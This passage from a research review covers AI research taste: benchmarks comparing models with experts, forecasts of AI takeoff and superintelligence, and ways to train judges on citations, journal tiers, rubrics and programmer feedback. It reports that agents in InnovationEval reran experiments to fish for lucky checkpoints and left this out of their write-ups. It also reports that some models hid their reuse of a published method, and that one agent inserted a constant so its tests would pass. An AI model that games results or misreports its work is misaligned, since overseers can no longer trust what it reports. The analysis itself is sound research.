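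The shape of the curve may also explain part of the sudden change in December 2025. Experts improve quickly in their first few hours, so a weak model can raise its final score a lot and still only match an expert who has barely started. Close to the expert's final score, the same improvement takes an expert many hours. Models whose results improved steadily could therefore show a sharp acceleration in compute multiplier as they approached expert level.

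Jaffe and Sherburn's sensitivity checks fit this explanation. When they cut the runs short, while scores are still rising fast, the compute multiplier's recent doubling time gets longer and the doubling time for performance gets shorter, falling to 10.5 months with a five-hour budget. But the models may also have changed in some way that winter. The strongest hint of a break in final performance falls on the same date, although it is not significant.

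The compute multiplier is the relevant figure for estimating how much research a company can get out of its chips, but it measures only time saved on a single chip. A multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same hardware, not in the same time on half the hardware. Final performance is a better guide to whether models find things experts can't, and on these tasks the best models are only 9–14% ahead. The three-month figure doesn't mean that the quality of AI research doubles every three months.

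### Where the savings come from

The experts proposed about 49 experiments per run and Opus 5.5 about 24. These counts alone aren't very informative, because Fable 5.1, at least, combines several training runs into one experiment, while people usually change one thing at a time. This is a good reason to measure chip time instead.

Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical training runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

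Models may compensate by thinking more about each experiment. In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to generate 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. It often wrote down numerical predictions and stopping conditions in advance. It became 1.38 times as efficient, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance.

A model that can predict a result doesn't need to use chip time on the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. The best predictions were about halfway in accuracy between repeating the last score and the limit set by random variation in training.

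None of this required new ideas. Fable 5.0, with web access to look for earlier work, sorted 540 of the models' final solutions by originality. Most of the less efficient runs ended in a tuned version of a known recipe, and most of the more efficient ones in a combination of known components. Some solutions substantially changed a component, but none contained a component new to the literature. The same was true of the experts' solutions, of which 20% were tuned recipes, 72% combinations and 8% modifications by the same classification.

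### How far to trust the 2.3

Most of the width of the 95% interval comes from having only eight tasks when a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the tasks, but its multiplier is almost the same, 2.25, when all scores are based on the other seven.

The interval also leaves out the uncertainty from which experts happened to be recruited. Each task had about three human attempts, and the calculation treats the best of them as fixed, but a fourth expert might have found the winning solution in a quarter of the time. The comparison disadvantages the models in one way, because it sets their average run against the best human attempt.

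Secrecy helps keep the tasks out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether they resemble an AI company's work. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the tasks are unusually easy to score. Scoring a solution typically takes under ten minutes, and the validation score reliably predicts the final one. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, a setup closer to much real research, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks the drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts in this comparison had still been able to see their scores.

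Separating the Researcher from the Coder doesn't seem to distort the results. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 with the separate Coder and 0.80 when it did everything itself. A more basic limit is that TasteVal leaves out problem selection.

### Inventing a training method

The research group Epoch AI gave agents a task that demanded more originality. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results of this test, called InnovationEval. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model and beat a strong existing method with it. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which lets a model teach itself from its own earlier mistakes and was published too recently for either model to have seen.

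On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and some of its gain came from lucky reruns. Comparing the methods at similar elapsed times and leaving out the reruns reduced the figure to 15%. Even that remaining gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5 claimed that its method improved performance, but it did not.

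When the agents stopped making progress, they began repeating nearly identical training runs. This makes a useless method look better, because the best of many runs will score well above the average by chance alone. The transcripts show that both agents understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. The strongest experts in TasteVal had instead repeated runs to learn which improvements to ignore. The agents' reruns also took chip time that they could have used to test another idea.

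Their write-ups disclosed little of this. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of its measurements, and Sol didn't mention them. Both described their mechanisms in detail, though these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye aren't sure whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. Either way, a person would have had to check everything, which would use up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

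Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. They did better but still fell short of the paper's result. Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO. It had searched the starting code for the name, but its write-up didn't mention the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. It then presented another change as its main innovation, though it contributed little to the score.

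Since SDPO works, those negative experiments were misleading. Perhaps the implementation had a fault, or the tests were too small. Kirgis and colleagues saw agents make a similar mistake, dropping hypotheses after weak tests. A researcher with better judgment might have checked whether the experiment was sound before rejecting the idea.

### Why the two tests disagree

The best models beat experts on TasteVal, but models fell far short of a human result on InnovationEval. Some of the difference is because the top models on TasteVal are newer. Sol, which reached 15% on InnovationEval, was also below the experts on TasteVal. The models that did best on TasteVal haven't had a fair attempt at InnovationEval, because Astra and Fable 5.1 had already learned the answer and Epoch AI's results don't include Opus 5.5.

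But this can't explain why Sol did so much better on TasteVal, where its final performance was 0.92, than on InnovationEval, where it scored 0.15. Both scores are shares of a human gain over some starting point, but the starting points are very different. TasteVal's zero is a naive solution that any serious attempt should beat, while InnovationEval's is a strong existing method. If a competent standard recipe scored 0.8 on TasteVal, Sol's 0.92 would be only 60% of the way from that recipe to the expert.

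The rest of the difference probably comes from the tasks. In TasteVal, a good combination of known techniques is enough to match an expert, and most of the experts produced just that. InnovationEval requires something new, and it compares the agents with a success that people had thought worth publishing. Many human teams given the same 3,000 GPU-hours would also fail to invent anything as good as SDPO. Without results from such teams, the 15% shows how far the agent was from a good human invention, but not from a typical human researcher.

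InnovationEval also covers only one invention so far, and agents might do better on another. The evidence indicates that models are now very good at finding efficient ways to reach a defined goal with known techniques. The evidence on whether they can invent techniques is much weaker, and most of it comes from models that newer ones have surpassed.

### Research taste in forecasts

Once AI can write all the code for an experiment, chips to run experiments become scarcer than people to program them. Better experimental taste then has the same effect as more chips, which is why forecasters care about the compute multiplier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, builds its model of AI progress around this idea. The group has to estimate when coding will be automated, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) now prefer to base that estimate on how much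 AI speeds up software engineers. How fast progress goes after coding is automated depends heavily on how quickly research taste improves.

This can create a feedback loop in which better taste produces better AI, which has better taste. Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes six months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. An unlimited number of doublings would then take 6/(1 − 0.8) = 30 months in total, so some limit that this calculation leaves out has to stop the process. If each doubling takes longer than the last, research speed does not explode in this way. The AI Futures Project calls it a "taste-only singularity" when improvements in taste alone are enough to make each doubling faster than the last.

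Until recently, forecasters relied on judgment to set the rate at which research taste improves. Jaffe and Sherburn measured it against the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of model ability, using a benchmark that members of the AI Futures Project helped design. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index. The August 2026 version of the forecasting model, with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, used about 8 points per doubling. Changing that to 4.6 raises the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moves the median arrival of superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

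They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend continues, that it holds for experiments on thousands of chips, and that problem selection improves as fast as the abilities TasteVal measures. The last assumption is doubtful, since the political scientists' comparison in SnyderBench found that models' designs had improved much more than their questions.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much depends on it. This version of the model divides taste in two. One part is judging whether a gain in a small experiment will survive at full scale, which researchers can check by running the larger experiment. The other is judging whether the measured gain has any real value, which is much harder to check. If both improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI overtakes top experts at virtually all tasks in June 2027. If the second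 improves by only half a standard deviation, the date moves to February 2029. The half is an assumption that TasteVal can't test.

Whether progress can sustain itself also depends on whether people stay involved. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in which progress sustains itself if the return to better researchers is high enough. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, the trend would be enough over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If people still receive a third of research spending, it is enough only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

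In November 2026 the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward again, mainly because of METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was progressing. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a superhuman AI researcher as its milestone. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire its human ones than have the world's best human researchers without AI. A simple extrapolation of research taste puts this milestone in July or September 2027.

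Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that a growing supply of chips for experiments probably explains some of Anthropic's acceleration. If taste multiplies the effect of computing power, doubling either can produce the same speed-up. Forecasters who attribute progress from extra chips to taste will therefore overestimate how fast taste improves. Tadepalli also doubts that superhuman AI research would lead quickly to superintelligence, because progress in other fields may depend on data that AI companies can't produce by running more experiments.

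## Training on citations, journal decisions and expert ratings

To train research taste into a model, developers need labels that show which research is better, but experts are slow to produce them. The researchers who rated proposals for TASTE spent about ten minutes on each. Tong and colleagues instead used citation counts to label 720,341 pairs of papers. Reading both papers in every pair, at ten minutes each, would take about 240,000 hours, or 120 years of full-time work.

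### Learning to predict citations

The dataset pairs papers from the same subfield and about the same date, drawn from 2.1 million preprints from 2024 and earlier. Without this matching, a model could do well just by favoring older papers, which have had longer to collect citations, and papers from fields that cite more. In every pair, the more cited paper leads by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count. A pair with 10 and 2 citations qualifies, but a pair with 100 and 80 doesn't, because the lead is only 20%. Physics papers make up 83% of the pairs.

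The judge model sees the two titles, abstracts and dates, reasons in writing, and names the paper it expects to have more citations. It earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. During training it answers each question eight times, and each answer's advantage compares its reward r with those of the whole group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If six of the eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.73. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. If only two answers are right, each has an advantage of 1.73, so training reinforces a right answer more strongly when right answers are rare. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage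 is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. The reasoning isn't graded, so an answer that picks the right paper for a bad reason still gets the full reward.

The next table gives results for two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 30 billion and 4 billion parameters.

| Which paper in the pair has... | 30B before | 30B after | 4B before | 4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More citations (main test) | 69.7% | 82.7% | 58.1% | 77.3% |
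| More citations (papers from 2025) | 71.7% | 83.1% | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| More citations (biology preprints) | 65.0% | 70.6% | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Higher review scores at ICLR | 76.8% | 88.5% | 65.3% | 79.4% |
| More attention online | 78.1% | 86.3% | 70.5% | 82.6% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the main test without this training. The trained 30B judge got 11 more pairs right out of 1,000, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 was better on computer science, and the judge on physics and mathematics. Still, training on citation counts brought a fairly small open model up to the level of a leading one, which is impressive.

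The main test is also easier than the training data. In each test pair, the more cited paper has at least twice as many citations as the other and leads by at least 32. This may be why these scores are so much better than those in the earlier test on 38 reinforcement learning papers, where leading models had to rank every paper, including close ones.

### How much of the gain is consistency

As in the earlier test on predicting which method works, an answer counts only if it is correct with the two papers shown in either order, so random guessing scores about 25% and always picking the first paper scores zero. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model Tong and colleagues trained, went from 5.3% to 61.9%. It started far below random guessing, probably because it chose mostly by position, and much of its 57-point gain probably came from losing that bias.

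The same problem affects the 30B model to a smaller extent. Before training, it picked the right paper in both orders 69.7% of the time. Its accuracy in a single order was between 69.7% and 84.9%, depending on how many of the remaining pairs it got right in one order only. After training, the range is 82.7% to 91.4%. These ranges overlap, so the scores alone can't show how much of the 13-point gain is better judgment.

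How much a model learned also depended on the model. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 46% to 58% on the main test, while a Qwen2.5 model of similar size rose from 50% to 77%. Both were trained on the same labels, so some difference between the models before this training must have mattered. This bears on whether the training transfers judgment to a model or elicits judgment it already had.

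### New papers and other fields

A model might remember from pretraining which papers became famous. To rule this out, Tong and colleagues looked separately at 194 pairs of papers from September to December 2025, after the release of both Qwen3 models. The 30B judge still improved from 69.6% to 81.4%. This is good evidence that the judge can assess papers it has never seen. But Tong and colleagues counted citations in July 2026, when the papers were seven to ten months old, so the result reflects early popularity.

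They also trained a judge on computer science alone. Its accuracy on physics papers rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, compared with 81.2% for the judge trained on all fields. Some of what makes a paper popular is therefore common to both fields. The computer science set was only about a tenth as large as the full one, which may explain part of the gap between the two judges. The evidence for biology is weaker, because a gain of 5.6 points on 160 pairs amounts to only nine pairs.

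The test behind the 88.5% on review scores pairs papers from the top tenth of ICLR submissions by rating with papers from the bottom tenth, and the median gap is 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Editors rarely need help with pairs that far apart, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that citations teach a model what reviewers value.

### A tournament of ideas

Tong and colleagues then used the 4B judge as a reward model to train a second model that writes ideas. This model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. It does this several times for each paper, and the judge compares every idea in the group with every other. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

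r_i = (1/(G − 1)) Σ s(o_i, o_j)

Here G is the number of ideas in the group, and s(o_i, o_j) is 1 if idea i beats idea j and 0 if it loses. The sum runs over all the other ideas. Suppose there are four ideas, A beats all the others, B beats C and D, and C beats D:

| Idea | Wins | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

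Circular preferences cause no difficulty. If D had beaten B instead, then B, C and D would each have one win and a reward of 0.33.

The average reward in a group is always one half, however good or bad the ideas are, so four dull ideas receive the same total reward as four brilliant ones. The method can teach a model to write the best ideas it can, but it doesn't train it to recognize when none of its ideas is worth pursuing, which is part of screening.

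The training used 4,000 starting papers, and each group had eight ideas and so 28 comparisons. Tong and colleagues then tested the trained 30B model against its base model on 200 other papers. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro compared the two models' ideas, and the majority preferred the trained model's ideas 81.5% of the time.

An otherwise identical model, trained using the 4B judge without its citation training, won 73.0% of the time. An even contest would be 50%, so the judge without citation training accounted for 23 of the 31.5 points of improvement. Citation training added the other 8.5, about twice the standard error. It added more on papers published after the training period, where the win rate was 83.0% with it and 70.5% without it. Citation training seems to improve the reward, but a small model's existing ability to predict what would be cited was enough for most of the improvement.

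The trained model also won 61% of contests against GPT-5.2 and 58.5% against GLM-5, but lost to Gemini 3 Pro, winning 43%. These three models also judged the contests.

Nobody carried out any of the ideas. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the evaluation by noting that the three judges' majority vote picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. But real abstracts describe finished work. In one example, the starting paper argued that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what a model can already do. The trained model proposed rewarding unusual attempts when the model is uncertain, and its abstract described successful tests in mathematics, coding and science that never took place. The base model's abstract also contained invented results, so neither had an unfair advantage in that contest, but a model rewarded for winning such contests could learn to claim better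 results.

The judges in the final test, like the reward model, predicted which idea would get more citations. The 81.5% win rate therefore shows that the model learned to write abstracts that other models predict will be cited. When Si, Hashimoto and Yang paid researchers to carry out ideas, the ones from a model lost most of their early appeal. The ideas in this test could also lose their appeal if researchers carried them out.

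### Journals as a source of labels

*Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) takes its labels from the journal that accepted each paper. A later version, *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, covers eight fields and gives the full design.

Gong and colleagues began with management research and sorted 19 journals into four tiers, from exceptional to limited. A language model condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results, the authors and the journal. One pitch was about whether applicants who list video-game skills on a résumé look less employable than those who list volleyball. The researchers fine-tuned four models on 4,479 pitches to predict the journal's tier, then tested them on 120 pitches from articles published after June 2025, 30 from each tier.

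| Who predicted the tier | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Average of 11 leading models | 31% |
| Average editor or board member | 36% |
| Majority vote of junior researchers | 41% |
| Majority vote of editors and board members | 42% |
| Four fine-tuned models | 55–59% |

The training was cheap. The best of the four, with 4 billion parameters, needed about one hour on one chip.

The expert panel had 48 editors and editorial board members, but each rated only eight pitches, so a typical pitch got three ratings. Ties are common with three votes spread over four tiers, and Gong and colleagues dropped the 31 pitches that ended in one. The panel was right about 37 of the remaining 89, or 42%, which is the published figure. Counting the ties as failures would lower that to 31% of all 120 pitches, so the published figure, if anything, overstates the experts' accuracy.

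A larger panel would probably not have closed the gap. The 174 junior researchers gave each pitch about 21 ratings, and their majority vote reached only 41%. They averaged 36% in random subsamples the size of the expert panel.

### Ranking pitches and sorting them into tiers

The comparison is also unfair to the people and the untrained models because picking the right tier requires knowing where the boundaries between tiers lie, as well as how good a pitch is. The fine-tuned models were trained on thousands of examples of those boundaries, while the others had to infer them from a short description.

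The boundaries between tiers seem to have caused much of the trouble. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the 11 leading models never used the lowest tier. The editors agreed on a pitch's exact tier hardly more often than chance would predict, but they agreed moderately well on the order of the pitches.

Comparing two pitches from different tiers removes the need for boundaries. Gong and colleagues ran this test on 300 pairs, with guessing at 50%:

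| Model | Right about the better pitch |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on management journals | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.3% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 76.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.0% |

The untrained models are clearly good at pairwise comparison, even though they looked close to useless at naming tiers. Fine-tuning improved GPT-4.1 by about 8 points, which is well beyond chance but much smaller than the gap between 31% and 59% suggests. The pairwise result is more relevant for a laboratory that only wants to choose between proposals. No people took the pairwise test, so it is unknown how the editors would have done.

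### What carries over to economics

The first version of the study reported 70% accuracy in economics, from models trained on economics journals, as evidence that the method generalises. Gong and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on economics pitches after training it only on management journals. It chose the right tier 43.5% of the time, slightly less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro without such training (44.5%). The method works in both fields, but there is little sign that judgment learned in one helps in the other.

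Across the eight fields, the best fine-tuned model's accuracy ranged from 55% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Gong and colleagues suggest that psychology is easier because its publishing conventions are more standardised.

The list of journals suggests that a model may also be sorting pitches by topic. The third tier in psychology includes the *Journal of Happiness Studies*, and the lowest includes *Ecopsychology* and *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality*. A model could learn that pitches about religion belong in the lowest tier without learning what makes a study of religion good. The lower tiers in economics also include specialised journals, such as one on agriculture and one on post-Soviet countries.

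Gong and colleagues argue that shortcuts of this kind don't explain the results, because untrained models would not score so close to chance if superficial clues gave away the tier. But an untrained model has no information about which journals are in the study or which tier each belongs to, and training on thousands of labelled pitches could supply it.

They also tested whether the models relied on the wording of the pitches by cutting each one to about 50 words. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55% to 49%, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33%. GPT-4.1 evidently didn't need the longer text, but a 50-word pitch still reveals its topic, so a better check would compare pitches on the same topic from different tiers.

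Topic clues could also explain part of the study's most practical result, which is that the fine-tuned models' confidence was a fairly good guide to whether they were right. On the tenth of pitches where they were most confident, they averaged 95% accuracy across the eight fields. Gong and colleagues propose using the models for triage, so that editors spend their time on the uncertain cases. If the most confident predictions are the ones where the topic reveals the journal, triage would mostly automate deciding where a paper fits.

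Gong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about each pitch before naming its tier. It got 40%, well below the models trained to name the tier directly. Gong and colleagues think this kind of judgment is hard to put into words. Tong and colleagues' judges did learn to predict well by reasoning, but they were trained on about 160 times as many labels and chose between only two options.

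### Fashion, visibility and late recognition

Citations and journal decisions are proxies for the quality of an idea, and either can be wrong. The most obvious problem with citations is that they depend partly on visibility. One pair in Tong and colleagues' test of 2025 papers consisted of Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models and a paper on a new tool for extracting information from documents. The judge correctly predicted that Google's report would be cited more, partly on the grounds that reports from a famous laboratory get a lot of attention. This is a sound way to predict citations, but it has little to do with research taste.

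Gong and colleagues make this objection to citations in general. A paper's citation count depends on its journal and its authors' networks, which a reviewer can't take into account when deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing. Tong and colleagues address the objection with 541 pairs of papers. Both papers in a pair are linked to the same computer science professor and match in subfield and quarter of publication. Training improved both Qwen3 models' performance on these pairs, so the models must have learned more than which professors and universities are famous. But this control doesn't remove differences between co-authors, since the same professor may write one paper with a well-known team and another with a single student.

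Judges trained on citations became 8 to 12 points better at predicting which of two papers got more attention on social media, in the news and in policy documents. Tong and colleagues present this as evidence that the judgment generalises, but one would expect the same improvement if the judges had learned from citations to recognise papers that attract publicity.

Fashion is harder to control for. Tong and colleagues built a set of 245 pairs of abstracts with very similar meanings. Training added 8 to 12 points across both this set and the one matched by professor, so it is unlikely that the judge only learned which topics were popular. But two papers on the same topic can still differ in how fashionable their methods are. In one contest between ideas about finance, the trained model proposed adapting to live market data and the base model proposed handling missing data. All three judges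 preferred the live data idea, and one cited its trending methods, although missing data may be the more common problem in practice.

Editors also follow fashions, and Gong and colleagues warn that a model trained on their decisions may inherit a preference for incremental work and dominant schools of thought. They also trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on the recent pitches. It got 47% right, compared with 58% for the same model trained on newer articles, and it assigned pitches to the top tier about one and a half times as often as it should have. They conclude that the underlying signal lasts but journals' standards rise. Changes in what journals find interesting and the smaller number of older articles could also have contributed to the drop.

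Late recognition affects citations more than journal decisions. Tong and colleagues suggest modelling how citations develop over time. Until someone does this, their training will rate the idea in a neglected paper below the idea in a popular one of the same age. Editors decide before a paper has any citations, so training on their decisions doesn't require waiting for citations to accumulate. But the journal tiers aren't independent of citations. In seven of the eight fields, Gong and colleagues checked experts' nominations of journals against citation statistics and other rankings. Only the management tiers rest entirely on experts' opinions.

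Journals also judge the whole paper, not just the idea, so a strong idea with a weak experiment may end up in a minor journal and a modest idea with excellent data in a leading one. Gong and colleagues point out that even a perfect judge of ideas therefore could not always predict a paper's journal tier. Citations and journal decisions also leave out the ideas that researchers were right to drop.

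### Checklists as rewards

A developer could instead ask experts what good work should contain and reward a model for including it. A rubric is a checklist written for one particular task. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such checklists into rewards for questions in medicine and science. Each item has a weight w, and another model decides whether the answer satisfies it (c = 1) or not (c = 0):

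reward = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Suppose someone asks about chest pain. The checklist might contain an essential item about seeking urgent care (weight 1.0), an important one about asking for other symptoms (0.7), an optional one about explaining possible causes (0.3), and a pitfall item about avoiding false reassurance (0.9). An answer that does everything except ask about other symptoms earns 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. Gunjal and colleagues got slightly better results when they instead showed the grading model the whole checklist and asked for one overall score.

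They tested several sources of reward on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that comes with checklists written by physicians:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A model's overall rating | 23.9% |
| A model's rating, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Checklist by a model, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Checklist by physicians | 34.8% |
| Checklist by a model, given a reference answer | 35.9% |

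Physicians' checklists were no better than those a model wrote from a good reference answer. The model's checklists scored about 4 points lower without a reference answer, so having one mattered more than who wrote the checklist. This may not hold for research, because medical questions have much more settled answers than research proposals do. If it does, a developer should pay experts to write good examples and let a model write the checklists.

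*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to research plans. For each of 6,872 machine-learning papers, one model extracted the research goal and a list of features that any good plan should have, and another filtered the list to ten items. A 30-billion-parameter model then wrote plans for these goals, and a frozen copy of the same model graded them against the lists. The grader was no more capable than the writer, but checking a plan against a list is easier than writing a plan. A plan got credit for an item only if it satisfied the item and the relevant part had no general fault, such as being vague or needlessly expensive.

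Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans the model wrote before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of goals and approved 84% of the checklist items they reviewed. Their preference is better evidence than Tong and colleagues have for their ideas, because people did the judging, but nobody carried out these plans either.

This training improves experimental taste but not problem selection. Goel and colleagues say that the researchers who set the goals still judge novelty and value. One weakness of the checklists is that a plan can satisfy some items partly by repeating the request. In one example, the goal asked for a fully automated method that could handle a large number of software tools, and two of the ten items checked for those same features.

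Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, tried to fix this by taking the question from a paper's goal and background and the checklist from its method and experiments. By their measure, 3.7% of their criteria leak into the question, compared with 12–34% in earlier datasets. In three-way comparisons, models trained on their data won 58% of the time and models trained on an older science dataset won 28%. The fix may make a different problem worse, because a checklist based on one paper's method will tend to reward plans that resemble that paper, and a good plan that uses a different method could lose marks.

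Checklists can also supplement automatic tests. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise unsound steps in a mathematical argument even when the final answer is right. A similar item requiring every constant to correspond to something in the theory might have caught the 0.27 that Nguyen's agent inserted to pass its tests. But someone would have had to think of that item in advance, and Nguyen thought to ask what the constant corresponded to only after seeing it.

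### What it costs to ask experts

AI companies that have published such methods describe using expert judgment sparingly. Goel and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, used experts only for the final evaluation because involving them throughout development would have been slow and expensive. Even at Scale AI, a company that sells training data, Gunjal and colleagues had models write most of their checklists because expert-written ones are scarce. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, however, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) use feedback from subject-matter experts to guide the checklists that train their agents.

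Tong and colleagues also object that paid ratings reflect individual preferences, which can't stand in for the view of a whole community. The usual remedy is to combine more ratings, but this helped only a little in Gong and colleagues' study, where going from about 3 ratings per pitch to about 21 raised the junior researchers' accuracy from 36% to 41%.

TASTE suggests that the money would be better spent on discussion, which made the researchers' most confident preferences more consistent. Scoring and discussion together took roughly 90 hours of researchers' work and produced 166 clear pairs. Gong and colleagues used 4,479 labels for management, and collecting that many pairs at the same rate would take about 2,400 hours, or a little over a year of one person's time.

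That would be expensive for a university group but affordable for a company that trains leading models, though the proposals would have to be more varied than those in TASTE.

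## Training on what programmers accept and reject

Expert ratings cost money, but programmers who work with AI produce labels as a by-product when they accept or dismiss suggestions, rewrite generated code, stop an agent partway through a task or reject finished changes. The code editor Cursor predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that this feature handles over 400 million requests a day. Even if users saw only one prediction in a hundred, they would produce more labels in a day than the 720,341 pairs in Tong and colleagues' citation dataset.

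These labels are much harder to interpret than an expert's rating, because people aren't trying to rate anything when they produce them.

| Signal | What it may show | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a suggestion | The code is what the programmer wanted | Habit, or wanting a rough draft to edit |
| Dismissing or ignoring it | The code is wrong or unwanted | Slow reading, or an intrusive display |
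| Deleting generated code | The code isn't good enough | A change of plan |
| Interrupting an agent | The agent is on the wrong track | The agent is slow, or has already helped enough |
| Criticising a change in review | The change has a specific fault | One project's conventions |
| Merging a change | The code is worth keeping | Trusting the tests and not reading the code |

### What maintainers refuse after the tests pass

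Merge decisions, in which a project's maintainers choose which changes to accept, are the most deliberate of these signals. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how much information they add to automatic tests. METR had four active maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 changes by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes addressed problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that takes real faults in open-source software and grades each fix by running tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change.

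Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally merged, and accepted only 68%. METR adjusted each model's acceptance rate by dividing it by this 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would have an adjusted rate of 50%.

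The tests seldom rejected a valid fix. The other 31 changes had failed the tests, and maintainers found a valid fix among them for only one of the 27 problems those changes covered. People who reject code that passes the tests therefore do a lot of screening that the tests don't.

Maintainers refused some changes for serious faults, such as not solving the original problem or breaking other code, and others for poor quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards. They accepted barely more changes from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus's failures were only in quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. This suggests models can learn much of what maintainers look for, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the remaining problems.

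The study probably overstates how much human rejection adds today. Its newest model is more than a year old, and the agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the change. The maintainers also rejected 32% of changes that their own projects had once merged. This is a problem for anyone who wants to train on such decisions, because many of the labels would have been different with another reviewer or in another year.

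Written standards may be more consistent. According to AI Beat (2026), the company Cognition had more than 20 maintainers each spend over 40 hours building tasks for its FrontierCode benchmark. For each task, the project's own maintainer wrote a checklist that covers the scope of the change and the quality of the code as well as its behaviour.

### How closely programmers supervise agents

A merge decision comes at the end of the work, but programmers also steer agents along the way. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. They pushed back far more often, with a correction, a rejection or a report of failure after about 46% of prompts. (A language model classified the prompts, after checks against human labels.)

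Only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the project. Users chose not to keep about 30%, and the agents overwrote another 8%, typically after a user objected.

Code can survive without being good. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the final code, 65% of its output survived, compared with 56% where people and agents wrote the code together. The sessions with the higher survival rate also introduced about three times as many security vulnerabilities per line, according to an automatic scanner. Baumann and colleagues note that higher survival may reflect less scrutiny. The vulnerabilities fit that explanation but don't prove it, because the two kinds of session may also involve different kinds of software.

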